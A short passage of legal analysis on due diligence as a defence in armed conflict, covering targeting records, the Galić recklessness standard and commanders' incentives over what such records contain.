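Due diligence is a defence only if the uncertainty remained after a reasonable search, not if nobody searched. An armed force that wants to rely on this defence needs a record of what it observed and what it only assumed.

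Such a record also carries a legal risk for the people who keep it. A commander who approves a strike after reading "House never observed" will find it harder to claim that he did not consider that a family might be inside, and the Galić judges included accepting a possibility in their definition of recklessness. His lawyers have a reason to prefer a file without that line if courts look only at what he knew, but omitting it protects nobody if courts also ask what a reasonably well-informed commander would have known.
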